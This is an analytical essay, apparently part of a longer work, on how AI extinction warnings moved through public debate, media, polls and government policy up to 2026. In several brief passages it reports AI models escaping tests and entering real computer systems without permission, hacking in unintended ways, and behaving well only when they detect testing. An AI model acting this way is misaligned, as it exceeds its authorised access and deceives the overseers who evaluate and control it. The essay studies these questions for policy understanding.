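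In his reply, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but he also argued against Pinker's view of intelligence. Pinker holds that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that later models have been better than earlier ones at translation, poetry and forecasting all at once, often without specific training in each. He also listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and it then did. That record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of AI progress, but it has much less bearing on whether a very capable machine would turn against people.

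Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is a reply of about 50 pages published in November. It distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom" and opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one ending of the scenario, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points".

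Robbins also observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker therefore disputes the scenarios and the probabilities. Some sceptics also defend the people they disagree with. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that it would be "nice to dismiss" predictions of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, but that this would be wrong because many well-informed people make them.

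Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has both doubted the models' abilities and warned about their dangers. In 2022 he pointed out that GPT-3 didn't reliably give the right answer when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and they did. Marcus also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and argued that month that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. He was worried about unreliable systems that companies had already released to millions of people.

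## How news and social media changed the standing of the warnings

Most people learn about warnings of AI catastrophe from headlines or social media posts rather than by reading the exchanges between Pinker and Alexander. Journalists can make the same warning look serious or silly, depending on whom they quote, which section they run the story in and what picture they put above it.

### Speakers, sections and film robots

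For decades journalists relied on a small group of AI researchers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study by Brennen and colleagues of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured people in industry over academics. When coverage is this concentrated, a few famous researchers can change how the public sees the whole field by changing their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did in 2023.

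A few reporters also write much of the coverage. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that another team collected from four outlets over 11 years. Metz also wrote the *New York Times* article in which Hinton explained why he had left Google.

The section a news story runs in matters because readers expect to learn from a science story whether a claim is right, and from a business story who gains or loses money. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, after the company's board had recently fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lichtenberg argues that much of the public took these events for an internal company drama. By contrast, PBS ran the Associated Press report on Coxon's resignation under "Science" in September 2026.

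Pictures and comparisons from films can help or hurt a warning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help audiences imagine a loss of control. But they argue that the films also leave people thinking that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in a policy debate. They base this on earlier research and didn't test it themselves.

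### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Most studies of AI news before ChatGPT found a positive tone overall. Ryazanov and colleagues examined how coverage changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the release, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. They then used software to label each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

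After ChatGPT's release, the average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The share with at least one danger-related label rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the share of the labels that were warnings roughly tripled. Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. The readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The earlier sentences more often presented AI as neutral or as protection against some other danger.

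Much of this increase came from specific harms such as fraud and cheating in exams. But vague or very broad threats from AI also rose, from about 15% of the danger sentences to about 29%. Political leaders and company heads appeared more often too. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it includes the March letter and Hinton's departure but hardly any reaction to the statement. It also leaves out paywalled newspapers, including *The New York Times*.

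Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied a longer period and measured coverage of extinction more directly. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.24% of these, about 1,180, mentioned existential risks. About half mentioned harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems such as privacy violations and discrimination.

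These shares are approximate, because the model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. Even so, extinction was clearly a minority subject in the years when critics accused it of crowding out present harms. But a count of articles doesn't measure their prominence. One front-page interview with Hinton may have influenced more people than a hundred short reports on privacy. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, somewhat more than the 6.8% in left-leaning outlets.

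News coverage also simplified the choice. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and others in 2023. They found that one of the main public debates was whether to slow down or speed up AI development. They warn that it is hard to promote nuanced positions when people default to familiar frames like this one. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely, and wants more testing but no pause, fits neither side well. *Chemical & Engineering News* had similarly reduced the debate over nanotechnology to Drexler against Smalley.

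### The rise and fall in attention

Public concern rose with the headlines of 2023. In 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI when YouGov asked them for up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share was ten points higher after the extinction statement (YouGov, 2023). 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

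Fewer people thought of the danger first when AI came up. During the British government's AI summit that November, only 18% of Britons said they thought first of survival, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

Concern then fell among Americans, whom YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, as MarketingProfs reported, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, even around the open letters and the summit.

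In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, introduced *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* by saying, "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." People had started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. The guest was Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had come out the year before.

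Many people still believed in the danger without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 American voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Most of those who thought extinction was likely therefore didn't consider AI a top issue, at least as voters.

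Some of these beliefs may also have been loosely held. Android Central summarized an October 2025 Yahoo poll as showing that most Americans think AI will one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two views are compatible, since AI could help kill people without being smarter than them, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about AI that does surpass human intelligence.

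Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that campaigners should talk about something other than existential risk. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. Ten months later, a warning of extinction reached far more people than any AI researcher's resignation had before.

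### Coxon's resignation

By September 2026, reporters had events to cover as well as arguments. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed within about a week of each other that summer that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the letter on pacing AI development.

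Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he posted seven messages on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

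That last claim is about what AI developers believe, so other developers could confirm it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger did so within hours, agreeing with Coxon and writing that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

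Paul Christiano, who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the man who had just quit, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog (paddo, 2026). Amodei also published a plan to continue building AI.

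Some reporters softened the message. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believed it could "kill us all", but Huamani reported that "some working on AI development" believed it could "threaten human life". "Some" was probably more accurate, since plenty of AI developers don't expect extinction. But "threaten human life" made the claim much weaker, because many ordinary products can do that.

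The post far outran earlier resignations:

| Resignation | Message | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

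The first two counts come from Lichtenberg and the third from paddo. Huamani overstated the audience in writing that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, because X counts each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several views. The comparison between resignations still holds, since X counted all three in much the same way.

### First reactions

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had expressed alarm and Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting legislation to pause AI development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

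The Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning at a conference in Washington on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as existing fears collected in one well-written tweet. He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and government could reduce the harm. His department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, which gave him a reason to be unsympathetic to the company's staff. The Next Web reports no technical argument from him. Gary Marcus came closer to offering one, saying he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans.

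David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, treated the whistleblower's claims as a problem for investors, writing that Anthropic's stock market listing must wait until someone had investigated them. He took the warning seriously as a statement about a company, without accepting or rejecting the possibility of extinction.

The label "whistleblower" was misleading, however, because it suggests an employee who exposes hidden wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

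Others questioned Coxon's seniority or suspected a marketing ploy. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), whose full headline called that story much more complicated than it had first seemed.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is a fair reason to give less weight to his view of the company's internal conduct. But he had worked on advanced models for three years, and senior colleagues supported his account of what developers believed. He answered the charge of marketing by saying that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, and could have profited from it if frightening people really does raise the value of AI companies. However, he had accused OpenAI of recklessness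 and was encouraging governments to restrain it, which would be unlikely to increase the value of his shares.

### Why this post spread

Lichtenberg describes the change in what politicians would say as a shift in the Overton window. In the 1990s, Joseph Overton, a policy analyst in Michigan, developed the idea that politicians can safely hold only some of the possible positions on an issue, and that this range moves over time. Warning of extinction from AI had come within that range for senators of both parties. The concept describes the change but doesn't explain why it happened in September 2026.

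One explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a chain reaction in which hearing a belief often makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. For example, a reader who suspects that the danger is exaggerated may see ten acquaintances share Coxon's post, reasonably assume that they know something, and share it too. The next person sees eleven people sharing the post, although the eleventh added no information. People may also join in because doubt has become unpopular. A small accident early on, such as which large account shared a post first, can decide whether the cascade starts.

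A second explanation is that the public was already hostile to the industry. People angry about their electricity bills may have been ready to believe the worst of the companies responsible. Lichtenberg cites three organizations that say opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In earlier polls cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% of people were most worried about electricity costs and 21% about job losses. In June, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years.

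The third explanation is that current insiders confirmed the warning. Readers could dismiss a man who had just quit as a disgruntled former employee, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and led research on the problem. Axios reported that his support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

These explanations make different predictions:

- In a cascade, popularity itself persuades. If researchers showed people the same post with either a low or a high view count, those who saw the high count should find it more believable. Concern should also fade once people stop sharing the post.
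- If hostility to data centres was the cause, concern about extinction should have risen most among people who oppose them, and less in countries without such disputes.
- If the insiders' confirmation mattered most, people who read Coxon's post together with Hubinger's reply should be more persuaded than those who read only the post. Hour-by-hour records should also show sharing speed up after the reply.

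Nobody seems to have published such tests. The daily view counts can't show which explanation is right, because Hubinger replied so soon that almost all the views came afterwards. The explanations are also compatible. Lichtenberg says this of the first two, since an angry public makes a cascade easier to start.

The wording of Coxon's post probably also helped it spread. Coxon wrote about everyone dying and gave a date, while the line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post, which he calls "nearly identical", is a complaint about a company's priorities. Earlier message tests had found talk of extinction ineffective, but they tested campaign messages on survey respondents, not a resignation with colleagues joining in. Hostility to the industry best explains why politicians responded so quickly, because they had already seen voters turn against data centres. It is less convincing as a reason this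 particular post spread, since the hostility was months old.

All three explanations could be true even if Coxon is wrong. Kuran and Sunstein's cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Most people who viewed the post had no way to assess whether engineers could control a superintelligent machine, so its 169 million views can't be counted as assessments. Events between 2024 and 2026, such as the models' escapes from testing environments, may have been good reasons to take the danger more seriously, whether or not anyone shared the post.

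### Polls before and after

Polls published in the following weeks found widespread concern. Common Dreams reported that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described the findings of a Politico poll that week in much stronger terms, though people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified.

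At the end of the month, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is far above the 27% in Jain's survey, but the two questions are too different to show a change in opinion. People can more easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat than call extinction likely.

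The best comparisons suggest that public opinion moved less than politicians did. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Common Dreams reported a poll, published the day after Coxon resigned, in which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a bill by Sanders and a House colleague to restrain AI. The pollsters must have done most or all of the interviews before anyone had read Coxon's post. Concern about extinction had started to recover well before then, with YouGov recording an increase between March and the middle of 2025.

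The longer-term rise was concentrated among liberals. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

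Even after weeks of coverage about runaway AI, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

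## How governments took up, dropped and revived the concern

Only a government can make every AI company slow down, but governments can acknowledge a danger without doing much about it. The easiest way is for a leader to make a statement. A government can also appoint experts to study the danger, pay staff to work on it, or define it in a law that imposes duties and penalties.

Different kinds of government recognition of AI risk often change independently. In June 2025 the US government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and less than four months later California wrote a definition of catastrophic AI risk into law.

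### Speeches and a summit in 2023

In her State of the Union address, von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament that AI would improve healthcare and productivity, then quoted the extinction statement in full. She also called for a global panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change, that would include scientists, companies and independent experts (ANSA, 2023). The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI two years later.

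Her speech did not add extinction risk to European law. The AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for developers of the most powerful general models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for those developers. Those who sign it must assess four risks, including loss of control. The code drew far less attention than the speech, though it gave companies more to do.

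In October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. In a speech in London the following week, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, applied the word "existential" to present harms, asking whether it wasn't existential for an elderly man to be thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm.

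Sunak then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk but did not mention extinction. They promised to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", which committed them to very little. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a contributor to an effective altruism forum graded the wording "maybe B+" and hoped for agreements "with teeth".

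Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the institute's functions as testing advanced AI, doing basic safety research and sharing information. Its example of testing is analysing training data for bias. The United States, which had signed the same declaration as Britain, announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, but Congress gave it only up to $10 million for 2024.

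### How the International AI Safety Reports handle disagreement

The summit also produced an expert body to write a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, which the British government announced in a statement published by UK Parliament. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Its 96 contributors included experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

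Bengio's team divided the risk of losing control into separate questions rather than voting on it or averaging members' estimates. They defined loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause this, but disagreement about whether it might happen within several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

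The first International AI Safety Report described the abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, such as deceiving its overseers, and the reasons it might use them. Researchers can test whether new models have those abilities, which gives people who disagree about the probability something to check. The second edition, in February 2026, again judged that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control, but it reported that models more often recognized when researchers were testing them and so might behave well only during tests.

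This method lets the reports state officially that loss of control is possible without endorsing any probability. It suits a document for governments that disagree, and Bengio's own fears are so well known that a single probability from his panel would have invited suspicion. But a minister who reads that opinion "varies greatly" can't tell whether a tenth of the experts or half of them think loss of control is likely, and can cite the disagreement as a reason either to act or to wait. The reports call this choice the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may impose useless rules, while waiting for proof may leave society unprotected.

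### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Such harm could come, for example, from a weapon the model helped to make or from the model acting with little human oversight. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andrew Ng opposed it.

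Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove equally dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

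The first objection is reasonable, because the cost of training is only a rough guide to danger. But it supports a broader law, and most of the bill's opponents wanted a narrower one or none. The second objection makes sense for harms such as biased lending, which depend on what people use a system for, but less so for a model that can help design a weapon or escape its developer's control, which is dangerous wherever it runs. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

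Newsom rejected a bill but accepted that the danger it addressed was real, which a count of enacted laws would not show. He signed a different bill the following year.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it listed a model evading human control through deception among the dangers.

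Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. He said hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future. He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether they would benefit the public or the company.

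Vance offered no evidence that the danger had shrunk. Bengio's panel had published its first full report less than two weeks earlier.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement didn't deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

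The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. He told the center to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute affected research less than the new name might suggest. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

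### Loss of control enters state law

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of these things:

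- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 made catastrophic risk from AI a legal category in California, where most leading AI companies are based. AAAI's panel had associated the subject with science fiction writers. The law's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, but they don't have to be able to shut their models down.

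New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, days after Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Legislators had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

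In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a federal bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 deaths or more. That threshold is far below the scale of an AI catastrophe, but it has to be, because a law that applied only to extinction could never lead to an incident report. The figure can still sound callous outside a statute, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported a backlash, although California's law already had a similar threshold.

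### "Safety", "security" and "catastrophic risk"

| Official term | What it admits | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any harm from AI, from biased decisions to loss of control | How severe the harm could be |
| Security | Attacks by enemies and criminals who use AI | Bias, and accidents with no attacker |
| Catastrophic risk | A disaster above a stated number of deaths or amount of damage | Smaller harms, and any difference between 51 deaths and extinction |

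"Security" is the easiest of these terms for a defence ministry to accept, because it suggests a human enemy. The term can still cover loss of control if officials treat the AI system itself as a possible attacker, as Britain's institute does.

"Catastrophic risk" is the strongest admission, because it refers to a disaster and, in California, to a machine that escapes control, but it isn't the same as existential risk. Investors have received a blunter warning than most voters. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

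The word "superintelligence" also acquired a second official meaning. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, so government forms could now apply Bostrom's word for a machine that might end humanity to a chatbot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

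### The return of the warnings in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This is the process that Good expected to lead to an intelligence explosion. People could support developing these tools even if they disagreed about whether to slow down yet.

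Dario Amodei had already argued in June that the government should require tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman agreed within hours.

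The administration answered that companies could slow down by themselves. David Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead" and do so, since Amodei's company was the frontier (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and opposed a moratorium because of China.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls should monitor a model's alignment and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had recently done. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. He had previously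 said he had no concerns about extinction, but he now endorsed checks on whether AI systems do what people intend.

By contrast, a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed the week before would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The second criterion closely resembles Bostrom's scenario, but the first is vague, since AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks and a court would have to decide how many are enough. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little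 chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei answered Sacks's earlier suggestion by arguing that only a law could ensure every company complied.

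Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules written to suit them. He argued that these companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape control. Legislators can deal with much of it by exempting small developers, as New York did, but then Newsom's objection that small models may be dangerous too applies again. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify.

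People more worried than Amodei found the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wanted to pause first, then negotiate. Anthropic had volunteered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

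### What governments were responding to

The evidence only partly explains how governments' concern changed. Their concern grew in 2023, after GPT-4, and Congress became more concerned again in 2026, after AI models had broken into real computer systems. The accord's clause about hacking is a direct response to those incidents. But in 2025 the American and British governments dropped the word "safety", even though models were improving and Bengio's panel had just reported.

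Competition with China better explains why governments dropped the concern in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vance, Johnson and Trump have all presented AI as a race. Yet the rivalry was also intense in 2023, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in 2026, when the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Competition gives officials a reason to avoid slowing down alone, but it can also be a reason to negotiate, as Sanders argues by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

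Lobbying probably explains what the laws require better than it explains whether leaders believe in the danger. Companies fought SB 1047, and the laws that followed in California and New York had lighter duties or smaller fines. But governments don't simply do what leading AI companies ask. If they did, Congress would have acted in the autumn of 2026, yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new federal laws.

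The industry is also divided. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposed strict AI regulation. In November 2026 he and Altman published a call for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was proposing to slow the race while his company was winning it. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

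The timing of government interest roughly matches public opinion. American concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, and had recovered before senators took up the subject. Legislators facing midterm elections had reason to respond to voters angry about data centres and jobs, but many were tired of hearing about doom from the people building AI. Curi quotes Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complaining of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". The White House also resisted binding rules that most Republican voters told pollsters they supported.

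A simpler explanation for the American reversal of 2025 is the change of president. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he repealed it before any of that year's summits or reports. That explanation doesn't fit Britain, where the same Labour government that renamed the institute had promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it took office. In November 2026 another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

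The American midterms will test how much party control matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees support for strict regulation among the new members, but expects any bill to face a president who prefers light regulation. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

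## Asteroid impact: from laughter to a funded search

American politicians have yet to agree on a law against AI catastrophe, but they have made NASA look out for asteroids, another possible cause of human extinction. It has searched since 1998 for those large enough to threaten civilization. In 2005 Congress told it to look for objects as small as 140 metres across, according to a statement on SpaceRef. In 2016 NASA also became responsible for defending the planet from asteroids (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*).

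A generation earlier, columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids in a speech. Scientists called this reaction the "giggle factor", because people laughed at the danger before considering whether it was real. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) describes how the subject became respectable. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, attended many of the meetings he describes and co-wrote a book that he credits with bringing the danger to politicians' attention, so he may overrate his own circle's influence.

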